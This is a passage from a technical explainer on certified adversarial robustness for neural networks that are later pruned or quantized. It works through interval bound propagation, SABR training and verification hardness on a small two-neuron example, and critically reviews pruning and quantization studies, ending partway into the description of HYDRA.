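# Certified training for neural networks that will be pruned or quantized

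## What a robustness certificate is, and how pruning and quantization change a network

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing from one layer to the next. An image classifier may have millions of weights. A very small change to the input, often one that a person would not notice, can give a wrong class the highest score. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that the network correctly classifies every input within a stated distance of a given input, which rules out adversarial examples within that distance.

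Engineers usually compress a network before running it on a phone, a car or a sensor. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or deletes whole units, and quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Both change the weights. A certificate is a proof about one exact set of weights, so the original network's certificate does not carry over to the compressed one. The compressed network may still be robust, but showing this requires a new proof. Xu and Singh (2025) observe in *Compression Aware Certified Training* that most work has kept certification and compression apart, with certified training aimed at full-precision networks and compression methods seldom taking certificates into account. Certified training for compression combines the two by looking for weights that, once compressed, can be proved robust on as many inputs as possible.

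### Perturbation radius, margin and certified accuracy

An attacker may replace an input x, whose correct class is known, with any x′ in which each coordinate differs from the original by at most ε. The experimenter fixes ε, the perturbation radius, before training and testing. The allowed inputs form a box centred on x, called the ℓ∞ ball, though other measures of distance exist. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

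The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, formulates certification as minimising the margin over all x′ in the box. If the smallest margin is positive, no allowed change alters the answer.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B, is enough to show all of this:

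h₁ = ReLU(2·x₁ + 0.5·x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in such networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let the score of A be h₁ and the score of B be h₂ + 1.9, so the margin for A is h₁ − h₂ − 1.9. At the input (1, 1), which belongs to class A, h₁ is 2.5 and h₂ is 0, so the margin is 0.6.

With ε = 0.1, the attacker can choose any point whose coordinates both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The worst choice is (0.9, 0.9), where the margin is 2.25 − 0 − 1.9 = 0.35. This is positive, so the network is robust at this input and radius. For a general ε, the worst point is (1 − ε, 1 − ε), where the margin is 0.6 − 2.5ε. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.24, which is the exact certified radius, and no method can certify this input on this network at a larger radius. A cruder proof method will certify a smaller radius, so a reported certified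 radius depends on the method as well as on the network and the input.

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists at the chosen ε. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) reported 52.38% standard and 35.13% certified accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The network therefore classified about 17% of the test images correctly without a certificate. Some of these images have adversarial examples, and for others the proof method may have been too weak to prove robustness.

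Attacks bound the same quantity from the opposite side. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that raise the network's loss and moves the input back into the box after each step. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starting points, at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a two.

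### Interval bound propagation, layer by layer

Of the ways to prove a certificate, interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least computation. It replaces each input and activation with a range and computes these ranges layer by layer, from the input to the output. Each range has a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b gives a new centre Wμ + b and a new radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the range. The whole process takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

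In the example, both inputs start with centre 1 and radius 0.1. Before its ReLU, the first unit has centre 2.5 and radius 2·0.1 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.25, so it ranges from 2.25 to 2.75. The second has centre 0 and radius 0.2, so it ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. The ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and raises the lower end of the second to 0. The margin is lowest when h₁ is smallest and h₂ is largest, which gives 2.25 − 0.2 − 1.9 = 0.15. Because this is positive, IBP certifies the input at ε = 0.1.

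The true worst margin was 0.35, so the IBP bound was 0.2 too low. This gap arises because IBP treats the units' ranges as independent, even though both depend on the same input. The first unit reaches its minimum at (0.9, 0.9) and the second reaches its maximum at (1.1, 0.9), so no single input produces both. For general ε the IBP bound is 0.6 − 4.5ε, so the largest radius it can prove here is 0.133, a little over half of the exact 0.24.

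Gowal and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by bounding the margin directly from the last hidden layer, instead of bounding each class score and subtracting. Both methods give the same result in the example as written. But suppose the score of A were 2·h₁ and the score of B were h₁ + h₂ + 1.9, which leaves the margin unchanged as a function of the inputs. Bounding the scores separately now gives at least 4.5 for A and at most 4.85 for B, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.35 and the proof fails. Bounding the margin directly still gives 0.15.

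IBP's bounds get looser with depth. The radius at a unit is multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, which is 2.5 and 2 in the example. Müller and colleagues measured growth factors between 10 and 100 in most linear and convolutional layers of real networks. ReLUs shrink the ranges by much less, so in a network not trained for IBP the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. Such a network may be robust on many inputs, but IBP will certify almost none of them.

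### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove certificates. It is sound if it never issues a certificate for an input that has an adversarial example in its box. It is complete if it also certifies every input that has none. IBP is sound but incomplete. At ε = 0.2 the example network is robust at (1, 1), but IBP proves only that the margin is at least −0.3, which is too weak for a certificate. Proofs of soundness usually assume exact real arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the ideal certified radius from the one that a program computes in floating point, which may not be sound.

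Tighter verifiers keep track of how each quantity depends on the input. In the example, only h₂ causes difficulty, because the range before its ReLU, −0.2 to 0.2, contains zero. Such a unit is called an unstable neuron because it is on for some inputs in the box and off for others. A linear relaxation replaces its ReLU with a straight line that lies above it over the whole range, here half the incoming value plus 0.1. Substituting this line for h₂ gives a margin of at least 1.5·x₁ + x₂ − 2, whose smallest value in the box is 0.25. This is better than IBP's bound of 0.15 because the relaxation keeps both units as functions of the same x₁ and x₂.

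Splitting the problem into two cases closes the rest of the gap. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the second unit is off and the margin is 2·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 1.9. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, it is on and the margin is x₁ + 1.5·x₂ − 1.9. Both expressions are linear, and the minimum of each in the box is 0.35, the exact answer. This method is called branch-and-bound. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes it as running a fast approximate verifier and splitting the problem only where that verifier raises a false alarm. One unstable neuron gives two cases, and k unstable neurons can give 2ᵏ cases.

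No known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case, because verification, which asks whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output, is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves this, repairing flaws in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. The difficulty lies in finding the right on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Once the pattern is given, the network becomes linear and a linear program can check it in polynomial time. Verification is therefore also polynomial when the number of ReLUs is bounded, since the number of patterns to check is then bounded too.

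Sälzer and Lange show that the choice is hard by encoding 3SAT in a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. For each clause, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of the three terms is true and 0 when none is. The sum of these expressions can reach the total of their maximums only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. A program that could always verify networks quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

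The hardness result still holds for networks that are, in effect, very sparse or very coarsely quantized. Sälzer and Lange prove it for networks with a single hidden layer, for networks in which each unit has at most two non-zero incoming weights, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the problem stays NP-complete for ReLU networks only four units wide. Exact integer arithmetic can make verification harder still. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verifying quantized networks against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists believe PSPACE to be a larger class than NP. Approximation is also hard. The *SoK* survey by Li and colleagues reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee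 even a constant fraction of the true certified radius.

All of these are statements about the worst case, and training has a large influence on how close a real network comes to it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues counted 65.5% of ReLUs as unstable in a network trained only on PGD examples, against 1.18% in a network trained with IBP. (They used IBP ranges for the count, which overstates instability.)

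Practical verifiers work in stages. The widely used α,β-CROWN first runs an attack, then computes bounds without any splitting, and starts branch-and-bound only if both are inconclusive (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). It stops at a time limit and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that bounds the worst margin from above and below, stopping when the upper bound turns negative (a counterexample) or the lower bound turns positive (a certificate). Unknown results count against the network. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, allowed an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a weaker relaxation on the images that timed out, and counted the rest as attackable. Certified accuracy thus depends on the verifier and its time budget, and anyone comparing two figures should check that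 the verifier and budget were the same.

### The IBP loss and SABR's small box

Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the correct class has a much higher score than the others. Training for robustness should lower the worst loss in the box, which is as hard to compute as the certificate. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point that PGD has found, which is at most the true worst loss. Certified training uses an upper bound. For IBP that bound is

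L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l_y))

where l_y is the lower bound on the score of the correct class, uᵢ is the upper bound on the score of class i, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. With the direct bound on the margin, the exponent is minus the lowest margin that IBP allows. In the example the ordinary loss at (1, 1) is ln(1 + e^(−0.6)) = 0.44, the true worst loss at ε = 0.1 is 0.53, and the IBP loss is 0.62.

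Gowal and colleagues minimise κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the IBP loss. They start with κ = 1 and lower it, typically to ½. They also found it necessary to raise ε slowly from zero to its target. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this reduced the share of test images without a certificate from 78.22%, the previous best, to 67.96%. IBP is the loosest bound available, but the method works because the network adapts during training until the bound becomes fairly tight. Training with tighter bounds tends to give worse results, which Müller and colleagues attribute to harder optimisation problems.

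The adaptation has a price. IBP penalises the network for ranges that no real input produces, and the weights shrink in response, taking standard accuracy down with them. SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), the method of Müller and colleagues, reduces the penalty by propagating a smaller box:

1. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1 and set the small radius τ = λε.
2. Run PGD in the full box to find a point with high loss.
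3. Move this point, if necessary, to the nearest point within ε − τ of the original input, so that a box of radius τ around it stays inside the full box.
4. Compute the IBP loss on that small box.

With λ = 1 this is IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. Xu and Singh instead use λ for the weight that Gowal and colleagues call κ. In the example with λ = 0.5, PGD finds (0.9, 0.9), step 3 moves it to (0.95, 0.95), and the small box covers 0.9 to 1.0 in both coordinates. IBP now gives a margin of at least 2.25 − 0.1 − 1.9 = 0.25 and a loss of 0.58, which is closer to the true loss of 0.53 than the loss from the full box.

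The SABR loss is not a sound bound, however, since it covers only part of the box. Suppose a poor attack had stopped at (1.1, 1.1). The small box would then run from 1.0 to 1.1, and IBP would report a margin of at least 0.5, although the true minimum over the full box is 0.35. This does little harm during training, but it means a SABR loss can't serve as a certificate. Müller and colleagues ran a separate branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB, after training. They needed it because, as λ falls, the share of images that plain IBP can certify drops quickly, while the share that MN-BaB can certify at first rises.

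SABR's gain over the best-known version of IBP training depends heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% standard and 62.84% certified accuracy, against 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP. At 8/255, SABR reached 52.38% and 35.13%, against 48.94% and 34.97%, a gain of only 0.16 percentage points in certified accuracy.

### Pruning

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they contribute least to the output. The engineer picks a sparsity s, the fraction of weights to set to zero, and finds the absolute value below which that fraction of the weights lies. The appendix of Xu and Singh's paper gives this threshold as the (1 − s) percentile, but it should be the s percentile. Following the appendix literally with a target sparsity of 70% would remove only 30% of the weights.

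Global pruning uses one threshold for the entire network, so a layer whose weights are all small may lose most of them. Local pruning sets a separate threshold for each layer and removes the same fraction of weights from each. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, leaving scattered zeros in the weight matrices. Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels or neurons, ranked for example by the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of absolute values) or the ℓ₂ norm (the root of the sum of squares) of their weights. This leaves a smaller dense network, which runs faster on ordinary hardware without special support for sparse matrices. Some methods then retrain the remaining weights.

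The smallest weight in the example is the 0.5 that links x₂ to h₁. Pruning it changes h₁ to ReLU(2·x₁). At (1, 1) the margin is then 2 − 0 − 1.9 = 0.1, so the network still answers correctly and a test of standard accuracy would not detect a problem. But at (0.9, 1), inside the box that IBP had certified, the margin is 1.8 − 0 − 1.9 = −0.1, so the old certificate is false for the pruned network. Pruning reduces the exact certified radius from 0.24 to 0.05, and the radius that IBP can prove from 0.133 to 0.025.

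Pruning does not always hurt in this way. Removing the whole unit h₂, which has the smaller ℓ₂ norm of the two, changes the margin to 2·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 1.9 and eliminates the only unstable neuron, and IBP then proves the full radius of 0.24. But the removal does damage at another input, (1.5, 0.1), which the original network assigns to class B with a margin of −0.25 for A and the pruned network assigns to A with a margin of 1.15. A certificate concerns one input, so measuring both effects requires certified accuracy over a whole test set.

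### Quantization

Uniform quantization restricts each weight to an evenly spaced grid, whose spacing q is called the quantization step. Rounding a weight to the nearest grid value moves it by at most q/2. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network against the worst weight change of limited size, relies on this bound. The bound holds only under two conditions, which real software may break. First, rounding must be to the nearest value. The general formula in the appendix of Xu and Singh rounds down, which can move a weight by almost q, although their proof of the q/2 bound uses rounding to nearest. Second, every weight must lie within the range of the grid, because clipping a weight to the end of the range can move it by any amount.

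Two formats, int8 and fp16, recur in the literature. Int8 stores each weight as one of 256 integers and multiplies it by a scale factor. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 2, as in the first layer of the example, adjacent values are 3/255, or about 0.012, apart, so rounding moves no weight by more than 0.006. Fp16 stores each weight as a floating-point number in 16 bits instead of the usual 32. Its values are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, and closer together for smaller numbers. Real deployments often also round the activations, the signals between layers, and a bound on the weight error does not cover that.

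Quantizing with a step of 0.6 is unrealistically coarse, but it makes the effect easy to work out by hand. The weights 2, 0.5, 1 and −1 become 1.8, 0.6, 1.2 and −1.2, all within the permitted 0.3 of their original values, and the constant 1.9 stays the same. The margin at (1, 1) drops to 0.5. This time IBP still certifies the input at ε = 0.1, but only narrowly, with a proven margin of at least 0.02. We could not have predicted this from the half-step bound alone, because that bound also allows every weight to move by 0.3 in the harmful direction, which would push the clean margin below zero.

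| | Full network | Weight 0.5 pruned | Unit h₂ pruned | Rounded to step 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lowest margin at ε = 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| IBP lower bound at ε = 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Exact certified radius | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.208 |
| Radius that IBP can prove | 0.133 | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.104 |

### The order of work

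The first step in producing a certified compressed network is to compress the existing network as it will be compressed for deployment, and to measure standard and certified accuracy before and after, using the same ε and verifier. If accuracy drops too much, the next step is to train with an objective that accounts for both the perturbation and the compression. The trained network is then compressed with the tool that will produce the deployed weights, since a different threshold rule or rounding mode gives a different network. Finally, the verifier is run on those weights, because neither a low training loss nor the full network's certificates can replace this check.

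The last step, judging the result, is easy to get wrong because a new method can look good against a badly tuned old one. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained certified-training methods under equal conditions and found that the claimed advantage of recent algorithms dropped significantly once the older baselines had a fair training schedule, the same certification method and well-tuned settings.

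## Measuring what compression does to a network not trained for it

Compression may barely lower an ordinary network's certified accuracy, in which case the network needs no special training. Pruning can shrink the margin by changing the class scores, but it can also tighten the verifier's bounds by deleting terms from the sums through which a perturbation spreads.

Both effects occurred in the two-neuron network. IBP subtracts an allowance for the perturbation from the clean margin. Pruning the weight 0.5 reduced this allowance from 4.5ε to 4ε but reduced the margin far more. Deleting h₂ reduced the allowance to 2.5ε without reducing the margin at (1, 1). In a network with thousands of units, which effect is larger varies from input to input, and we cannot tell in advance.

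Pruning isn't guaranteed to tighten the bounds, either. Setting weights to zero never widens the ranges entering the first layer of ReLUs. But if pruning removes a negative weight, a unit that was off for every input in the box may switch on for some of them, and its range can then widen the bounds in later layers. When pruning does reduce the number of unstable neurons, branch-and-bound starts from tighter bounds and has fewer cases to work through before its time limit.

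### Early work

*Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2019) pruned four CIFAR-10 networks to a tenth of their size. On average, they kept 93% of their standard accuracy and 85.0% of their verifiable robust accuracy. The relative loss in verifiable accuracy was about twice the loss in standard accuracy, although the method used the same robust training objective before and after pruning, which gave these networks more protection than an ordinary one. However, Le and Cao (2026) cite *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) for the finding that pruning improves verifiable robustness.

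Vaishnavi, Krish and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Compressing Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, studied a different kind of compression, knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. They asked whether ordinary distillation is enough to compress a certifiably robust network, and which changes to the transfer would improve it. They describe their work as the first study of how model compression and certifiable robustness interact, which may be true for distillation, but the 2019 pruning results came earlier. Distillation has since been used in certified training itself, as in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which uses adversarially trained teachers to improve certified students. Neither paper shows what pruning or quantization does to a certifiably robust network, because a distilled student gets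 entirely new weights.

### Pruning and the spread between seeds

The most direct recent test of pruning on ordinary networks appeared in January 2026, in the first version of Le and Cao's paper, then titled *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*. For each of two datasets, they trained ten networks that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training images. They pruned all ten at each of nine levels, retrained them, and tried to verify 100 inputs per network. The datasets were MNIST and a set of images of the Martian surface, which the network must sort by whether they show frost.

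On MNIST at ε = 0.007, an average of 54.3 of the 100 inputs were verified for the unpruned networks. The average rose to 59.7 at 40% sparsity and fell to 16.6 at 80%. Taken alone, these averages suggest that light pruning helps verification and heavy pruning hurts it. The abstract also claims a benefit from pruning ratios of 70% to 90%, although the experiments went no higher than 80%.

The variation across seeds is too large to support the first half of that reading. The standard deviation was 28.9 inputs for the unpruned networks, 27.1 at 40% pruning and 14.3 at 80%. If we treat the two groups as independent, the apparent gain of 5.4 inputs at 40% has a standard error of about 12.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a large loss to a large gain. The drop of 37.7 inputs at 80% is 3.7 times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

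Treating the groups as independent is too pessimistic, though, because the networks at every pruning level come from the same ten baselines. Le and Cao could have compared each network with its own pruned version, but they report only the mean and standard deviation at each level. A paired comparison would remove the variation between networks that persists after pruning. With ten seeds, a paired test at the 5% significance level would detect a gain of 5.4 only if the counts before and after pruning had a correlation of about 0.97. Such a high correlation is possible but hard to reach, particularly when the networks are retrained after pruning. Comparing several pruning levels also raises the chance that one of them beats the baseline by luck.

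Le and Cao later rebuilt the paper around this spread and retitled it *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. The new version keeps the result for unpruned MNIST networks at ε = 0.007 but drops the pruning comparison. The claim that light pruning helps therefore rests on the first version alone, whose data are too noisy to support or refute it. A spread this large could easily mask a real gain of five inputs.

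The networks in the later version are small, four-layer ResNets (a common type of image network). Le and Cao stopped training each one when it reached a fixed test accuracy, 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. The MNIST networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their certified results differed by 83 points between the best and worst seeds. All ten networks were tested on the same 100 images, so the choice of images cannot explain the differences.

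The measured spread depends on the radius. On MNIST the mean count fell from 81.6 at ε = 0.006 to 22.3 at ε = 0.008, with standard deviations of 22.3 and 20.5. The spread was widest between these two radii, where about half the inputs had certificates. Both radii are less than a tenth of the 0.1 usual for certified training on MNIST, which shows that ordinary training provides little certified radius. On the Mars images, Le and Cao tested six radii between 0.0003 and 0.0009. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 at five of them and 11.8 at the largest.

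Le and Cao compare these figures with the best improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, which is below the highest standard deviation on either dataset. Their conclusion that such improvements are probably unconvincing goes too far, because their networks had only ordinary training, while the papers in the survey mostly train for certified robustness, which can change the spread considerably. The Mars figure of 11.8 is also the highest of six, and was not significantly larger than 9.85 (p = 0.171). But the warning does apply here, because the network to be compressed has had no certified training.

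Training many seeds and keeping the best might avoid the problem. To test this, Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 96.6% on MNIST but ranged from 31.1% to 83.4% on the Mars images. Part of this difference is expected, because at most radii the Mars networks differed by only about six inputs in 100, and differences that small are hard to reproduce on 50 images. Le and Cao also call seed selection unsound, since it treats the seed as a setting to tune on test data. That is a strong objection to a claim about a training method, but a weaker one for someone deploying a particular network, because a certificate applies to that network however it was obtained, provided that a fresh set of images gives the reported accuracy.

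### The theorem that pruning cannot hurt

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward, when an adversary shifts each observation by at most ε. It proves that pruning individual weights can never worsen a certified bound on how much value the adversary takes away. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. This result seems to make the measurements in this section unnecessary.

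The bound has the form

value lost to the adversary ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

where α depends on the size of the rewards and on how quickly later ones are discounted, and c depends on how random the agent's actions are. Only L̃ depends on the weights. It limits how far the outputs can move when the input moves by a given distance, a quantity known as a Lipschitz constant. For ReLU networks it is the product, over all layers, of the smaller of two matrix norms:

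L̃ = ∏ min(‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖_∞))

‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column, and ‖W‖_∞ is the largest such sum in any row. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase a sum of squares or a sum of absolute values, so neither the layers' factors nor their product can grow.

This is correct, but it concerns an upper bound on a loss, and the loss may rise while the bound falls. It also doesn't account for how well the agent performed before the attack. If we prune every weight, L̃ is zero and the adversary cannot reduce the agent's reward, because the agent ignores its observations. A classifier pruned in the same way gives every image the same label, so it is perfectly stable but wrong on most images.

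We can test the theorem on the two-neuron network, with class scores as its outputs instead of actions. The first layer has ‖W‖_F = 2.5 and √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖_∞) = √(3 · 2.5) ≈ 2.74, so its factor is 2.5, the smaller of the two. The output layer passes h₁ and h₂ straight to the scores, so its factor is 1 and L̃ is 2.5. After we prune the weight 0.5, both quantities for the first layer equal √6, and L̃ drops to about 2.45. The sensitivity bound improves by 2%, as the theorem requires, but the exact certified radius falls from 0.24 to 0.05.

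Computing certified radii from L̃ shows that the pruned network loses certified robustness mainly through its margin. If each input moves by at most ε, the input vector moves by at most √2·ε. The vector of two scores then moves by at most √2·L̃ε, and the difference between the scores changes by at most √2 times that, or 2L̃ε. At (1, 1), the margin under perturbation is therefore at least 0.6 − 5ε for the full network, which certifies a radius of 0.12, and at least 0.1 − 4.9ε for the pruned network, which certifies only 0.02. Pruning slightly reduced the perturbation term, which the theorem covers, but it also cut the unperturbed margin by five sixths, which the theorem does not cover.

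L̃ can behave so regularly because it ignores which ReLUs are on or off. Pedley and colleagues derive a sharper bound from the network's sensitivity near a particular state, but they note that this bound may not shrink under pruning. The bound based on L̃ is also very loose. With the settings they list (a discount factor of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the actions), α·c is about 79,000 times the largest possible reward for one step. An adversary can reduce the total reward by at most 200 times that one-step reward, which is the gap between the best and worst possible totals. At the ε = 0.075 used for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the bound is informative only if L̃ is below about 0.034, whereas L̃ is 2.5 in the two-neuron network.

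The experiments fit a more modest claim. Pedley and colleagues pruned agents during training on three simulated robots, with five seeds each, and tested them against four kinds of attack. Robust reward improved by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6 at the best sparsity. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it rose at first and then collapsed beyond 50% sparsity. The adversary's share of the loss may well have kept shrinking, but the agent walked too poorly for that to matter. Because these results come from attacks, they are not certificates. Someone who has to certify a pruned classifier still needs to measure it rather than rely on the theorem.

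### Quantization

Rounding lacks even pruning's partial tendency in one direction, since it moves some weights up and others down. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that, for a single input, each extra bit need not bring the network closer to the original and make it more robust.

Giacobbe and colleagues start their explanation with the rounding of one number. With one bit after the binary point, 5/16 (0.3125) rounds to 1/2, with two bits to 1/4, and with three bits to 3/8. A network that gives the right answer only when this number exceeds 0.3 would therefore be right with one bit, wrong with two, and right again with three. They built a network with one input, four hidden units and two outputs that behaves this way over a whole interval of inputs. It is robust with one or three fractional bits and open to attack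 with two. All its weights fit exactly into the coarsest format, so only the rounding of the signals between layers causes the change. Any bound on the error in the weights would be zero here and miss the problem.

They then measured the effect on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, trained in floating-point arithmetic and then quantized to between 6 and 10 bits. For each version they ran an exact verifier that models the hardware's integer arithmetic, at a perturbation of one or two brightness steps. At least one method ran out of time on 56 of the 300 test images, which leaves 244. The missing images may include many of the hardest cases.

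| Share of 244 images (%) | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 73.4 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 94.7 |
| Robust accuracy | 69.7 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Robust only before quantization | 25.0 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| Robust only after quantization | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |

Robust accuracy over the whole set never fell as bits were added, but some individual images lost robustness. Some were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10 bits, while others were vulnerable at 7 bits and robust at 8. At 10 bits, robust accuracy equalled that of the original network, but one image had lost its robustness and another had gained it. Applying the original network's certificates to the 10-bit network would therefore have falsely certified one image.

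At 6 bits, standard accuracy drops by 21 points and robust accuracy by about the same, so most of the damage is misclassification of unperturbed inputs. A test of standard accuracy would have caught this, but it would have been less reliable at 7 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues report a gap of 3 to 4 points between standard and robust accuracy at every precision, but in their results the gap is 5.3 points at 7 bits. The choice of format also depends on the measure, since 90% standard accuracy takes 7 bits and 90% robust accuracy takes 9.

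A second experiment shows that ordinary testing can miss the effect of quantization. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students who differed only in gender. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision, but the largest difference rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits.

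Attacks cannot safely replace a verifier here. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), an MNIST network with 100 hidden units withstood attack better as its weights went from 10 bits down to 1. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Giacobbe and colleagues compared a stronger, repeated form of this attack with their exact results. It found every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about a tenth of them at 7 bits. Some of the apparent robustness of coarsely quantized networks may therefore come from attacks that work badly on them. In addition, a fifth of the attacks that fooled the original network failed against the 10-bit version.

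These are ordinary networks, but measurement is still necessary after certified training alone, since Xu and Singh report losses for SABR networks rounded to fp16 and int8.

### A measuring procedure

1. Train at least ten networks that differ only in their seed, and stop them all at the same standard accuracy. Verify each one before compression at several radii, including one at which about half the inputs have certificates. At a radius where nearly all or nearly none do, compression can change the margins a great deal without changing the count.

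2. Compress every network at several levels on both sides of the one planned for deployment. Keep a copy from before any retraining. If retraining follows, give the uncompressed networks the same extra training as well, because otherwise we can't tell whether a gain comes from the pruning or from the additional epochs.

3. Use the same inputs, verifier, time limit and hardware before and after. Le and Cao point out that the 2025 neural network verification competition got different results from the same verification on different machines, because of floating-point errors. For quantized networks, the verifier has to model the rounded arithmetic.

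4. For every network and input, record one of four outcomes: certified, misclassified, open to attack, or unknown. Count the certificates lost and gained separately, since a net change of zero may hide many of both. An input that goes from certified to misclassified has lost its margin. One that goes from unknown to certified may have been robust all along and become easier to verify.

5. Compute the change for each seed, then report the mean and standard deviation of these changes. Pairing makes a large difference to the cost. With a standard deviation of 28 inputs, as in Le and Cao's MNIST networks, detecting a gain of five inputs with 80% power takes roughly 490 networks in each group if the groups are independent. If the counts before and after compression have a correlation of 0.9, about 50 seeds are enough. Ten seeds will reveal only large losses, such as the one at 80% sparsity.

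6. If the results are used to pick the best seed or compression level, verify that choice again on inputs that played no part in picking it.

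## Pruning to one target size with a certified objective

If too many inputs lose their certificates after pruning, the next step is to use a certified loss during pruning. When the target size is fixed in advance, say a tenth of the original weights, this loss can guide both which weights to remove and the retraining that follows.

Magnitude pruning ignores the loss, so it can remove a weight that the certified bound depends on. In the two-neuron network, pruning the smallest weight, 0.5, lowered IBP's bound on the margin at (1, 1) from 0.15 to −0.3. Removing the weight 1, which links x₁ to h₂, raises the bound to 0.35, because h₂ then stays off throughout the box. The IBP loss is 0.62 for the full network, 0.85 without the weight 0.5 and 0.53 without the weight 1, so a rule based on the loss would keep the smallest weight and remove a larger one. However, one input is not enough to decide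 which weight to remove, because switching off h₂ changes the network's answer at (1.5, 0.1). Practical methods therefore average the loss over the training set.

The main pruning methods of this kind appeared between 2020 and 2024. None of their networks reached the 62.84% certified accuracy of Müller and colleagues' dense SABR network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Comparisons between networks within one paper are therefore more useful today than the absolute figures.

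### HYDRA

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, treat the choice of weights as a training problem. They look for the mask, a list of zeros and ones with at most k ones, that gives the lowest average robust loss when it multiplies the weights of a trained network. Gradient descent cannot adjust zeros and ones directly, so they learn a score for each weight instead:

1. Train the dense network with a robust loss for 100 epochs.
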